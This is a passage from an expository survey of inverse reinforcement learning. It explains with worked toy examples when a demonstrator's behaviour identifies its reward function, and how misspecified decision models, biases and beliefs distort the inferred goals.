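for every state and action. This is a set of linear equations, usually with more equations than unknowns. (An observer who doesn't know λ should also try multiplying one candidate by a positive constant first.)

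Suppose the observer suspects that the agent likes being in B, which would mean a reward of 1 for each step that begins there. The other suspicion is that it likes arriving in B, with a reward of 9 for moving there and 0 for everything else. Subtracting the first reward from the second gives four equations:

| Step | Equation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stay in A | 0.1 v(A) = 0 | v(A) = 0 |
| Move from A to B | v(A) − 0.9 v(B) = 9 | v(B) = −10 |
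| Stay in B | 0.1 v(B) = −1 | Holds |
| Move from B to A | v(B) − 0.9 v(A) = −1 | Fails, because the left side is −10 |

No v satisfies all four equations, so behaviour can tell these candidates apart. The equation that fails is also a clue to which behaviour will differ. An agent that likes arriving at B will keep leaving to arrive again, while one that likes being there will mostly stay.

If the second candidate also makes the agent lose 9 whenever it leaves B, the last equation becomes v(B) − 0.9 v(A) = −10, and all four hold. Earning 1 for every step in B then has the same effect on behaviour as gaining 9 on entering B and losing 9 on leaving, so an observer could not learn which goal the agent has, however long they watched it.

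### Why mistakes are informative

Skalse and Abate determined what behaviour leaves ambiguous about the reward under each of the three common decision models. They let the reward also depend on the next state, which adds a second kind of ambiguity that they call S′-redistribution. S′-redistribution moves reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the action's average reward.

If we treat the woman's crossing of the plank on her way to the village as a single step, and assume nothing afterwards matters to her, two opposite rewards can explain her choice equally well. If she gets 1 for crossing and 0 for falling in, stepping onto the plank is worth 0.9 on average. If she gets 0 for crossing and 9 for falling in, it is also worth 0.9. Her choice of route therefore can't show whether she prefers crossing or falling in, although a preference for falling in would have to be specific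 to falling off the plank, since she didn't go in from the bank. Switching between these rewards is an example of S′-redistribution, which can also change the reward of impossible steps by any amount.

Skalse and Abate proved that the behaviour of a Boltzmann-rational or entropy-maximising demonstrator determines its reward function except for potential shaping and S′-redistribution. Neither changes how the reward function ranks policies in the environment where the observer learned it. Conversely, two reward functions that rank all policies alike can differ only by these two changes and multiplication by a positive constant.

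They conclude that the ambiguity of these models is not a problem as long as the environment stays the same. That standard is fair for choosing policies on the agent's behalf, but it doesn't settle whether the agent likes being in B or likes arriving there.

Optimal behaviour is compatible with a much larger set of reward functions than noisy behaviour is. The observer can choose any values for the states, give the best actions just enough reward to produce those values, and let the value of every other action fall short by any amount. In the example with A and B, all four rewards can vary within limits, whereas noisy behaviour leaves only two free numbers.

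A demonstrator who makes mistakes reveals more than one who doesn't, because both noisy models make serious mistakes rarer than minor ones. An observer can therefore infer how bad a mistake is from how often it occurs. If the agent in A moves four times as often as it stays, moving must be worth λ log 4, or about 1.39λ, more than staying. If it always moves, the observer learns only that moving is better.

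For example, suppose leaving B gives a reward of −10, staying there gives 1, and both actions in A give 0. Call this the penalty reward. Under either the penalty reward or the habit reward, an optimal agent moves to B and stays there. But the two rewards rank suboptimal behaviours differently. Starting from A, the penalty reward gives a return of 0 for settling in A and about −47 for moving back and forth for ever, while the habit reward gives a higher return for moving back and forth. An optimal agent does neither, so observing its behaviour can't reveal this difference.

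If the agent is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, an observer can quickly tell the two rewards apart from its behaviour. The agent leaves B one time in five under the habit reward and about seven times in a million under the penalty reward.

Skalse and Abate found that optimal behaviour determines the ranking of all policies only in special cases, such as an environment with a single state and two actions. An observer can still identify the best policies if the agent sometimes takes each of the actions tied for best, but can't be sure of them if the agent always breaks ties the same way.

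All this assumes that how often an agent makes a mistake depends on how much reward the mistake loses. If an agent errs one time in five regardless of what is at stake, its behaviour reveals no more about its goal than an optimal agent's would. The agent in the example errs one time in five in both places, so it might well be of this kind.

### A distance between reward functions

When several reward functions fit the observed behaviour, it helps to know how different they are, but comparing their values directly is misleading. As points with four coordinates, the habit and deposit rewards are 13.5 apart, although they produce the same behaviour. Reversing every sign in the habit reward gives an agent with exactly opposite preferences, but the reversed reward is only 4.6 from the original.

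Skalse and Abate developed a family of distances, called STARC for "standardised reward comparison", that avoids this problem. Their standard version takes three steps:

1. Among all the rewards that differ from the given one only by potential shaping and S′-redistribution, find the one with the smallest sum of squares.
2. Divide it by its length, so that multiplying a reward by a positive constant makes no difference.
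3. Take half the straight-line distance between the two results.

The habit reward becomes −0.71 for staying in A, 0.04 for moving to B, 0.71 for staying in B and −0.04 for moving back. The deposit reward becomes the same four numbers, so the distance between the two rewards is 0.

| Compared with the habit reward | STARC distance |
| --- | --- |
| Deposit reward | 0 |
| Constant reward | 0.5 |
| Penalty reward | 0.64 |
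| Habit reward with every sign reversed | 1 |

A distance of 0 means that two rewards rank all policies alike, and 1 is the maximum. The distance limits how much harm a wrong reward can do. Suppose someone switches from one policy to another because the inferred reward favours the switch. The loss, measured by the true reward as a share of the gap between the best and the worst policy, is at most a constant times the distance. In the worst case, it is at least another constant times the distance, so a large distance means that a large loss is possible. Both constants depend on the environment.

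Any two rewards that fit the same Boltzmann-rational or entropy-maximising behaviour are at distance 0. For optimal behaviour, the largest distance within a feasible set depends on the environment. Skalse and Abate didn't calculate it but expect it to usually be quite large. The penalty reward is slight evidence for this, because it fits the same optimal behaviour as the habit reward but is further from it by this measure than a reward that expresses no preferences. These distances hold only for the environment in which the observer watched the agent, and they can be very different in a new one.

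### Picking one reward from the set

People often want a single reward function, so they add a rule to select one. Economists who study sequences of choices usually fix the reward of some reference action, such as doing nothing, at zero. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) generalises this to rules that fix a weighted average of the rewards in each state, and shows that any such rule selects exactly one reward function from the feasible set of an entropy-maximising agent.

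The choice of rule can completely change which goal the observer infers. If staying has reward zero in both places, moving from A to B has reward 13.86 and moving back has reward −13.86, so the agent cares only about the journeys. If moving has reward zero instead, staying in B has reward 0.73 and staying in A has reward −0.73, so the agent cares only about where it stays. Both interpretations fit the behaviour perfectly, so the observer needs some other reason to believe that the reference action has zero reward.

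*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* also shows that, in the same environment, the difference in value between any two policies is the same whichever reward is chosen from the feasible set, as in the table of returns above. Anyone who only needs such comparisons can use the logarithm of the observed probabilities as the reward without further work.

Restricting the form of the reward is more useful, because behaviour can contradict the restriction. Suppose the observer assumes that the agent cares only about where it is, so that both actions in a state have the same reward. The behaviour in A then requires v(B) − v(A) to be log(4)/0.9, or 1.54, and so does the behaviour in B. A reward of this form therefore exists, and each step in B gives 1.54 more reward than each step in A. If the agent had stayed in B with probability 0.6 instead of 0.8, the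 behaviour in B would have required a difference of 0.45, and no reward of this form would have fitted the behaviour in both states.

Cao and colleagues give the general condition under which this restriction leaves only a constant undetermined. When each action has a certain outcome, the agent's choices must link all the states, directly or through a chain of links. Two states are directly linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state. A and B are linked because an agent in A can stay there or move to B.

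### Tasks with a deadline

Kim and colleagues found a class of tasks in which behaviour determines the reward of every action, up to one constant added to all of them. These tasks end at a known step, their reward function doesn't change over time, and an action always has the same result in a given state. The demonstrator is entropy-maximising and starts from a known state.

Without a deadline, the agent with the deposit reward and the agent with the habit reward behaved identically, but a single final decision is almost enough to tell them apart. On its final decision in B, the deposit agent can get 8.39 for leaving or 0.78 for staying. It has no later chance to collect the deposit, so it leaves with probability 0.9995. The habit agent stays with probability 0.8, as it always did.

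If λ = 1 and there is no discounting, the probability of each trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so the ratio of two trajectories' probabilities determines the difference between their total rewards. Kim and colleagues call a task weakly identifiable if behaviour determines these differences between trajectories from the same start, and strongly identifiable if it also determines the rewards of the individual actions. The observer can calculate the individual rewards from the totals by solving a set of linear equations, one for each trajectory, if the possible trajectories are varied enough.

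The equations can fail, as in the case of a ferryman who must cross the river at every step but can choose among several landing stages on each side. Whatever he chooses, he is on the west bank at every even step and on the east bank at every odd one. A bonus for being on the west bank would add the same amount to every plan, so his choices can't show whether he prefers that side. If he could wait at one of the landing stages, he could change when he is on each bank, and his waiting would be evidence of which side he prefers.

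Kim and colleagues turned this into an exact condition. They use a graph with a point for each combination of state and action, and an arrow from each point to every point that can come next. They assume that every point can be reached from every other and that the task is already weakly identifiable. The task is then strongly identifiable, for a late enough deadline, if and only if the lengths of all loops in the graph have no common divisor greater than 1.

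In such a graph, some starting point leads to every point in exactly the same number of steps, T₀, and a deadline of at least 2T₀ steps is enough. If even one point has an arrow to itself, meaning an action that can repeat without changing anything, a suitable deadline exists. Kim and colleagues also give a test for common divisors that takes time proportional to the number of arrows, so an observer can check even a large task.

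In the paper's hypothetical experiment, a neuroscientist wants to infer what mice value from how they run through a maze with cheese, traps and the scent of female mice. The paper recommends including a spot where the mouse can stay still. This advice rests on the theorem, not on experiments with mice, and such a spot is not always enough. In the example with A and B, the agent can stay still in both, but its reward remains ambiguous without a deadline.

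The observer must also know the reward for the final state. If someone refunds the deposit to an agent that ends up in B, the deposit reward and the habit reward again predict the same behaviour at every step. Cao and colleagues extended the analysis to final states that have their own reward, and they assume that the observer knows this reward.

Randomness in the environment can also make goals impossible to tell apart from behaviour. Kim and colleagues describe an environment where every action leads to a random state, and one state gives 10 more reward than the others. The agent can't influence where it goes, so it acts exactly as it would if all states gave the same reward. They left the conditions for identifying goals in random environments to future work. Cao and colleagues show that it is sufficient, in addition to conditions like those above, for the agent to have at least as many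 actions with genuinely different effects in each state as there are possible next states.

### A perfect fit without a goal

Suppose a garden gate swings in the wind and an observer checks it once a minute. Whether the gate is open or closed, it is open a minute later 80 per cent of the time. If the observer calls the two positions A and B and treats swinging as an action, the gate behaves like the agent in the example. The habit reward and the deposit reward both fit this behaviour perfectly, even though the deposit reward gives a high reward for closing.

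Cao and colleagues' result guarantees such a fit for any behaviour that can be written as a policy with no zero probabilities. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* points out that one solution is always available without any search. In that solution, the reward of each action is the logarithm of its probability and every state has value zero, so the "goal" only restates the behaviour on a logarithmic scale.

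A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that an agent has the inferred goal, or any goal. An observer who can choose any reward for each state and action can find rewards that match the behaviour of an agent pursuing that goal, an agent pursuing a different one, or the gate.

A fit is informative when it could have failed. A reward that depends only on the state is a better test because it has fewer free numbers. With 10 states and 5 actions, it has 9 free numbers, apart from the constant, to match 40 independent probabilities, which leaves 31 checks it could fail. The gate example has only one such check, which the gate happens to pass. Passing more of them would make it more likely that "wants to be in B" is a good summary of the behaviour, though a strong enough spring on the gate could also produce a steady preference for being open.

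Ideally, the goal lets the observer predict something that the record of past behaviour doesn't. For example, if someone blocks the usual way from A to B, an agent that wants to be in B will look for another way, whereas a gate that someone has wedged shut will stay shut.

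## Modelling how the demonstrator decides, and what follows when the model is wrong

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a student who misses a deadline to show how much an inferred goal depends on the decision model. The student starts writing a paper a month before it is due, expects to need two weeks, and finishes late. An observer who assumes that she is optimal must conclude that she wanted to lose sleep and hand the paper in late. One who assumes that she gives too much weight to the near future might conclude that she enjoys writing at night. The likely explanation is the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long a task will take. An observer who knows about it will conclude that she wanted to finish on time.

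Assuming that the student's errors are random doesn't solve the problem. She would then overestimate the time as often as she underestimated it, so the observer couldn't tell whether she had wanted to finish earlier or later than she did. It would be convenient to skip the decision model, or to learn it from the same behaviour as the goal.

### Why behaviour can't supply its own decision model

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that an observer can't infer both an agent's reward function and its decision model from its behaviour without further assumptions. They call the decision model a planner, a function p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy. An observer who sees the policy π looks for a pair with p(R) = π. Every reward function is part of such a pair, because a planner can ignore the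 reward and always return π. Unless the observer restricts the planner, every reward function is therefore compatible with the behaviour.

In the first orchard example, pulling a surplus fruit was worth 3.5 to the worker and leaving it was worth 1.8. Two other workers would do the same:

| How he decides | What he wants | Value of pulling | Value of leaving | What he does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
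| Picks the best option | Large apples | 3.5 | 1.8 | Pulls |
| Picks the worst option | The exact opposite | −3.5 | −1.8 | Pulls |
| Follows fixed habits | Nothing | 0 | 0 | Pulls |

Watching the workers in other orchards wouldn't tell them apart, because the second worker's two reversals cancel out everywhere and the third worker's habits can cover every situation. This problem is therefore worse than potential shaping, which a change in the situation can sometimes expose. Noise in the workers' choices doesn't help either, since a Boltzmann-rational worker with β = −1 and the opposite reward pulls with probability 0.85, the same as the original worker with β = 1.

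The difference matters to a helper, who should thin the trees for the first worker and leave them crowded for the second. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Everitt and colleagues which implies that no policy is a safe compromise, because every policy loses, under some reward function, at least half as much as the worst possible loss.

Preferring the simplest explanation does little to rule out the second and third workers' pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. If we take the shortest program for the true pair and add an instruction to reverse both the planner and the reward, it prints the second worker's pair and is only slightly longer. If we instead add an instruction to work out the policy, store it as habits and set the reward to zero, it prints the third worker's pair. We can also add this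 last instruction to the shortest program for the simplest pair that fits the behaviour, so the habit explanation is always close to the simplest one available.

They also argue, without a proof, that the true pair is much more complicated than that, because a full account of a person would include the size of every bias. With anchoring, for example, people who have just looked at the last digits of their social security number offer prices influenced by those digits, more so for chocolate than for wine. Behaviour contains these effects but doesn't show which are biases and which are preferences. People disagree about that, and some change their minds after hearing an argument.

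This part of the argument is only as strong as its examples. The second worker's pair doesn't depend on it, but the weak point there is the phrase "slightly longer". If each extra bit of program halves a pair's probability, ten extra bits make the pair about 1,000 times less likely, which could be enough to rule out the second worker's pair. But the programming language determines which pair needs the extra bits. In a language whose basic command picks the worst option, the first worker's pair would be longer. Choosing a language whose basic command picks the best option already assumes something about how agents behave.

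### Assumptions that break the tie

Inferring rewards from behaviour requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. These are assumptions about which rewards are likely, or what counts as roughly rational, that can't be derived from observation alone. People often agree when they judge each other's motives, so they must share some assumptions of this kind.

Their example is a poker hand in which Alice holds a full house and Bob can beat her only if he has both of the remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, which is consistent with two goals that are exact opposites in this hand. She may want the money and think the odds favour her, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think his confidence means he has the tens.

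If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether her decision to call depends on the cards or on Bob's behaviour. This works only if a variable named "cards" really represents the cards, and it is even harder to establish what represents what in a human brain. We could also watch her play when she knows Bob's hand, but then we assume that she can act on her goal when she has the facts, which seems safe but is still a normative assumption.

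A person's choices can fit more than one description of what they want. Most people choose 110 dollars in 31 days over 100 dollars in 30. Thirty days later, some of them would rather take 100 dollars that day than 110 the next. An agent with a constant discount factor would never switch. We could describe these people as patient but easily tempted, or as impatient and bad at predicting what they will want. Someone managing their savings would have to pick one of these descriptions.

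Shah and colleagues built algorithms on normative assumptions. They assume that the demonstrator plans the same way in similar tasks. They also assume either that the observer knows the reward in some of the tasks or that the demonstrator is close to optimal. In the orchard, if we know that the worker wants large apples from one row and we see him thin it, we can rule out the possibility that he picks the worst option. We can then apply what we learned about how he decides to the next row, where we don't know his goal.

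An experimenter can create known rewards by paying people for points, but those people may also want to go home early, and the observer would then mistake that wish for a bias.

### Learning the bias

To test these assumptions, Shah and colleagues simulated demonstrators on random 14 × 14 grids, each with seven squares that carried a reward or a penalty. One demonstrator was optimal. Another was short-sighted and noticed only nearby rewards. A third overestimated how reliably its moves worked, and a fourth underestimated it. The last two gave too much weight to immediate rewards. One of them got stuck at a small reward along its route, while the other foresaw the temptation and took a longer, more dangerous route to avoid it. Each of the six also had a noisy version that chose its moves with Boltzmann probabilities.

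The observer's decision model was a neural network that could represent many ways of planning. In the first method, the network learned to plan like the demonstrator from 7,000 examples with known rewards. The algorithm then searched for rewards that would make the network behave as the demonstrator had in 1,000 other grids. The second method used no known rewards. The network started as an optimal planner, and the algorithm adjusted the network and the rewards together.

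The score is the true reward a perfect planner would earn by maximizing the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum. The last two columns average the published scores, first for demonstrators without noise and then for those with noise.

| Decision model | All 12 | Without noise | With noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assumed optimal | 67 | 87 | 47 |
| Assumed Boltzmann-rational | 80 | 75 | 85 |
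| Learned, some rewards known | 90 | 87 | 92 |
| Learned, starting from optimal | 86 | 87 | 86 |
| Assumed near-optimal, exact calculation | 72 | 96 | 48 |

Learning the decision model did better on average than assuming one, but almost all the advantage over assuming optimality came from the noisy demonstrators. With the plain Boltzmann demonstrator, assuming optimality scored only 8.5 per cent. Without noise, assuming optimality did as well as learning, even though five of the six demonstrators were biased. Shah and colleagues suspect this is because most of the demonstrators still reached the best square, and the observer only had to work out which square that was. The grids were therefore a weak test of whether learning a bias helps.

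The exact calculation in the last row uses a smooth version of a standard planning algorithm in place of the network. Shah and colleagues concluded that the benefit of learning a bias is much smaller than the loss from using a network that plans only approximately. They based this on the optimal demonstrator, for which the exact calculation scored 98 per cent and the learned models about 87. But for noisy demonstrators, the exact calculation scored 48 per cent and the network that had seen some rewards scored 92.

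When the network in the second method didn't start as an optimal planner, the score fell to 3 per cent. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument would lead us to expect this, because the algorithm then had no indication that the demonstrator was trying to do well.

### How wrong the model may be

No simple model of human decisions is exactly right, so it matters how much error the inference can tolerate. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) considered an observer who has unlimited data but fits the wrong decision model. They asked when the inferred reward is still guaranteed to rank all policies correctly, or at least to have the same optimal policies as the true reward.

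| Model the observer assumes | Errors that keep the whole ranking | Errors that keep the optimal policies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | A wrong β | Any, if the best actions in each state are still the likeliest |
| Maximum causal entropy | A wrong λ | A wider class with no simple description |

A wrong β does little harm because it scales every difference in value by the same factor. If a demonstrator chooses one action with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.2, the odds are 4 to 1 and the difference in value is log(4)/β, which is 1.39 if β is 1 and 2.77 if β is 0.5. An observer who assumes one of these values of β when the other is correct gets every difference wrong by a factor of two. This is equivalent to multiplying the reward by a constant, and it leaves the order of the actions unchanged.

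This works only if β is the same in every state. Suppose the orchard worker has picked fruit for years but is new to ladders. He makes the right choice about fruit 98 per cent of the time, and a mistake there loses him 1 unit of reward. He puts the ladder in the right place 82 per cent of the time, and a mistake there loses him 3 units. An observer who assumes β = 1 for both infers losses of 3.9 for the fruit and 1.5 for the ladder. The observer is right about what the worker should do in each case, because the worker usually does it, but wrong about which mistake is worse, and so would help with the fruit if there were time to help with only one.

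If a bias makes the wrong action more common than the right one, a Boltzmann observer will misidentify even the best action. For example, if the student puts off writing on most days and regrets it every time, the observer will conclude that she prefers to put it off.

An observer who assumes one standard model can also misinterpret a worker who follows another. Suppose one branch leaves the worker two ways to continue, each worth 5, and another leaves him one worth 5.5. An entropy-maximising worker with λ = 1 values the first branch at 5 + log 2, about 5.7, and the second at 5.5, so he chooses the first more often. An observer who takes him to be Boltzmann-rational will wrongly infer that the first branch has the higher reward.

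The optimality model tolerates no error, because a single slip, recorded as part of the policy, counts as one of the best actions.

### A small error in the discount factor

In these results, any difference in the ranking counts as a failure, however minor. Skalse and Abate recognised this limitation. They expected a nearly correct discount factor to lead to a similar ranking, and left the question for later work.

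Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that a small error in the model can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. They measured the error in the reward with the STARC distance, which is 0 for two rewards that rank policies the same way and 1 for two that rank them in opposite order. For all three standard models of the demonstrator, any error in the discount factor γ, however small, can put the inferred reward at a distance of at least 0.5 from the true one, which is as far away as a constant reward. The same holds for errors in the transition function.

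The agent that moves between A and B shows how this can happen. Suppose its true reward is the habit reward and its γ is 0.91, but the observer assumes 0.9. The observer infers the habit reward plus extra rewards of 900 for entering B, −100 for each step of staying there and −1,000 for leaving. If γ is 0.9, the extra rewards cancel out exactly, so the inferred reward fits the behaviour perfectly. If γ is 0.91, entering and then leaving loses 10 overall, because the 1,000 lost one step later now counts as 910. Staying in B for ever loses even more. The best policy for the inferred reward is therefore never to enter B, while the real agent spends most of its time there.

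The example depends on a reward with huge payments that almost cancel, which an observer has little reason to choose. If the observer assumes the reward depends only on the place, the same error in γ merely changes the inferred advantage of B from 1.52 to 1.54 per step. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the candidate rewards may avoid the problem, but the true reward must still be among them, and some agents do make payments that almost cancel, such as a deposit that is later returned.

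### When tiny changes in behaviour reverse the inferred reward

Skalse and Abate also proved that a tiny change in behaviour can completely reverse the inferred ranking. Their proof covers every decision model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward, including the Boltzmann and entropy models.

Suppose the worker pulls a fruit with probability 0.501 and leaves it with probability 0.499. At β = 1, the observer infers that pulling is worth 0.004 more than leaving. If the probabilities were swapped, the observer would infer that leaving is worth 0.004 more. The two behaviours differ in two choices out of a thousand, but the inferred rewards rank the options in opposite order, so their STARC distance is 1.

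Requiring the numbers in the reward function to have a certain overall size would not exclude such cases, because a reward function can meet that requirement with a large deposit scheme that has no effect on behaviour, while the preference that does affect behaviour is tiny.

This worst case is a problem when the demonstrator is nearly indifferent. It takes about a million observed choices to reduce the standard error to 0.0005, half the distance between 0.501 and an even split. A slight bias in the worker, or a few recording mistakes, could easily shift the observed frequency by that much.

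Small errors matter much less when the demonstrator has clear preferences. If the worker pulls with probability 0.8, a hundred choices give a standard error of 0.04, and an error would have to shift the probability by 0.3 to reverse the conclusion. For a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, we can restore a guarantee by assuming that the strength of the preferences, after removing any shaping, lies between two fixed limits. Rewards that differ by a given STARC distance then produce behaviour that differs by at least some minimum amount. A small enough error in the behaviour can therefore cause only a small error in the ranking, although how small it must be depends on the environment and the limits.

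Clear preferences have a different weakness:

| Probability of the better action | Inferred difference in value at β = 1 |
| --- | --- |
| 0.501 | 0.004 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 |

Raising the probability of choosing the better action from 0.99 to 0.999 removes nine mistakes in a thousand choices but increases the inferred difference by half. The observer has little doubt about which action is better, but also needs the size of the difference to compare one mistake with another, as with the fruit and the ladder.

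If the worker is nearly indifferent because little is at stake, he loses only 0.004 per choice if the observer mistakes his preference. If he is instead careless, with β = 0.001, the same behaviour implies that the options differ in value by 4. An observer who can't tell indifference from carelessness can't assume the worst case is harmless.

### Large errors in the numbers, and helpful irrationality

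Hong, Bhatia and Dragan studied how sensitive reward inference is to wrong models of people. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) summarises their result as showing that, in tasks with continuous actions, even arbitrarily small errors in the model can cause almost arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward parameters.

Skalse and Abate criticise that work for measuring error by the ordinary distance between the numbers in two reward functions. By that measure the habit and deposit rewards are far apart, so a large error may be harmless. But they reached a similarly pessimistic conclusion using a distance that does track the ranking, so their objection doesn't make IRL any safer.

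Skalse and Abate also object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward, which rarely exists, and that many of their results require strong log-concavity. Roughly, this means that the fit gets worse at a minimum rate as the reward moves away from the best one, so small errors in the data can't move the best fit very far. The condition fails whenever the candidates include rewards that differ only by potential shaping, because shaping doesn't change the fit. It might hold with a few well-chosen features, but Skalse and Abate point out that Hong and colleagues leave open whether it typically does.

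Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, compared many psychological models of biased decisions. According to Skalse and Abate, their experiments confirmed that a wrong model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that the errors shrink as the model improves. Chan, Critch and Dragan also found that an irrational demonstrator can reveal more about the reward than a rational one, provided the observer models the irrationality correctly.

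In one example, a person can go up or down for a reward but risks falling into a hole. One reward is worth 4 and the other 1, and the observer doesn't know which is which. A rational person walks away in either case, so the observer learns nothing about which reward she prefers. An optimist takes the risk and goes for the larger reward.

An observer with the wrong model of the demonstrator can misjudge how much she values a reward. Suppose the larger reward is worth 4, and trying for it carries a 0.3 probability of falling, with a penalty of 20. The attempt is then worth 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 20 = −3.2, so a rational person stays away. An optimist who puts the risk at 0.05 expects 0.95 × 4 − 0.05 × 20 = 2.8 and goes. An observer who knows about her optimism and one who knows the penalty but assumes she is rational both learn which reward is larger, but the second also concludes that it must be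 worth more than 8.5 to her, which is more than twice its real value.

### Bounds and labels in place of a decision model

Some recent methods don't specify how the demonstrator decides. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) requires only an upper limit on how much reward each demonstrator loses compared with the best possible behaviour. The feasible set contains every reward function under which each demonstrator's loss is within its limit.

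Suppose two workers repeatedly choose between pulling a fruit and leaving it. The method fixes the scale of the rewards, here by requiring the two rewards to be non-negative and add up to 1. Let D be the reward for pulling minus the reward for leaving. The first worker pulls 70 per cent of the time and loses at most 0.2 per choice on average. If pulling is better, he loses 0.3D, so D is at most 0.67. If leaving is better, he loses −0.7D, so D is at least −0.29. The second worker pulls 90 per cent of the time and loses at most 0.02, which puts D between −0.02 and 0.2. This range lies inside the first, so D must be in it to fit both workers.

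Each new demonstrator can only shrink the set or leave it unchanged. Kim and colleagues show that it must shrink if the new demonstrator does enough things that none of the others did and has a low enough limit. They also prove that demonstrators whose behaviour is varied enough and whose limits are nearly exact can together exclude every reward under which the truly best behaviour would be clearly suboptimal, even if none of them is close to optimal.

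As with an optimal demonstrator, the set always includes the constant reward, here D = 0. It can also exclude the true reward if a limit is too low. If D is really 0.6, the second worker loses 0.06 per choice, and declaring a limit of 0.02 removes the true reward from the set. The theory assumes this doesn't happen. But an observer needs to know something about a person's goal to judge how far they fall short of it. A supervisor may be able to estimate that a trainee wastes a tenth of the crop, but any limit declared for a stranger with private aims would be a guess.

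Kim and colleagues compare this method with maximum entropy IRL, which tends to give high rewards to frequent actions even when they aren't the best ones, and with methods that learn from a ranking of the demonstrators. For each of these two approaches, they construct cases in which the inferred reward remains wrong by a fixed amount while the error bound for their own method becomes as small as they like. They don't show that such cases are common.

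Schwarzer and colleagues instead train a neural network on recordings of behaviour labelled with the true rewards of various states, so that it learns to predict the rewards directly from the recordings. The behaviour doesn't have to be an attempt at the task. If people in the training data point at the cup they want, the network can learn what pointing means, whereas a Boltzmann observer would treat it as a poor attempt to pick up the cup.

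With enough data, the network's prediction approaches the average of the possible rewards, weighted by how probable each one is given the behaviour. If a recording fits two goals equally well, the network predicts the average of their rewards, and maximising that average is the best anyone can do without more information. This holds only if the network can represent the right answer and the new demonstrators come from the same population as those in the training data. For example, the predictions might be wrong for someone from a place where people point with their chin, if nobody in the training data does.

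In experiments by Schwarzer and colleagues, simulated robots handled objects in various suboptimal ways, so the researchers could calculate the true rewards. They acknowledge that this isn't possible for most complex human tasks, and suggest asking people to label goals or estimating rewards from speech and facial expressions. That requires a second inference about what people want, which needs its own model of how they decide.

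### Testing a decision model

Testing a method by how well it predicts unseen behaviour can be misleading, as experiments by Shah and colleagues show. They moved the walls in their grids and checked how often each method predicted the demonstrator's next move. For the optimal demonstrator, the best predictor was a version of the second method that hadn't started as an optimal planner. It was right 72 per cent of the time, but its inferred rewards yielded only 3 per cent of the maximum. The exact calculation yielded 98 per cent but predicted only 26 per cent of the moves. Exact prediction is difficult because several moves are often equally good, but this doesn't explain how the best predictor could be so wrong about the reward. Good predictions support the decision model and the reward in combination, but both may still be wrong.

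An observer can check the decision model by testing it on a demonstrator whose goal is known. For example, the observer could pay an orchard worker by the size of the apples on one row, infer his goal from the way he thins it, and compare the inferred reward with the payment scheme. If the inferred reward favours small apples, the decision model is probably wrong. The payment should be large enough to outweigh anything else he might care about, and the row should resemble the ones where his goal is unknown.

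Changing the stakes tests the Boltzmann model more directly. If the worker makes the better choice with probability 0.8, the odds are 4 to 1. Under the model, doubling the difference in value should square the odds to 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94. If he still chooses correctly only 80 per cent of the time over a few hundred choices, his mistakes don't depend on the stakes as they would under the model, and their frequency is a poor guide to what he values.

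Adding an option also tests the model. Under the Boltzmann model, the odds between two actions depend only on their own values, so adding a third action should reduce the probability of both by the same proportion. Suppose the worker walks home by the lane half the time and across the field half the time, and the owner then opens a second path across the field that is just as good. The model predicts that he will use the lane a third of the time. If he still uses it half the time, he probably chooses between lane and field first and then picks a path, and the observer should model the two decisions separately.

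Researchers can also compare different kinds of evidence about the demonstrator's goals. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) infers a single reward from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and the moments when a supervisor stops the agent, though it still treats the demonstrator as Boltzmann-rational. If the demonstrator's ratings and behaviour point to different goals when analysed separately, at least one of the decision models should be re-examined.

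When no such test is possible, the observer can repeat the inference with several plausible models and see which conclusions change. Suppose an optimal worker loses 1 unit of reward by pulling a fruit and gets the benefit one step later. If γ is 0.9, a thinned branch must be worth at least 1.1 more to him than a crowded one, and if γ is 0.3, at least 3.3 more. He prefers thinned branches in both cases, and only the strength of that preference depends on his patience. If he thins out of habit, he may have no preference. The observer can't rule this out by repeating the inference, but might be able to by changing what the worker is paid for.

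## Establishing what the demonstrator knew and could do

A man walks past a café on the corner and has his coffee at another ten minutes further on. An observer thought beforehand that the man was equally likely to prefer either café, and that he would go to his favourite with probability 0.9. The observer now assigns probability 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.90 to the man preferring the far café.

But he may think that the near café is closed, in which case he goes to the far one with probability 0.9 whichever he prefers. If there is a 0.4 chance that he thinks so, a man who prefers the near café goes to the far one with probability

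0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.42

and the observer's figure falls to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.42) = 0.68. The walk is also evidence about what he believes. The probability that he thinks the near café is closed rises from 0.4 to 0.55.

This calculation is the same whether the demonstrator is wrong or better informed than the observer. The near café may really be closed, and he may have read the notice on its door last week. Either way, he is acting sensibly given what he believes, and an observer who ignores his beliefs will mistake their effect on his choice for a preference.

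Watching him for longer may not help:

| Walks to the far café | Observer ignores beliefs | He forms a new belief each day | He has the same belief every day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.99998 | 0.98 | 0.71 |

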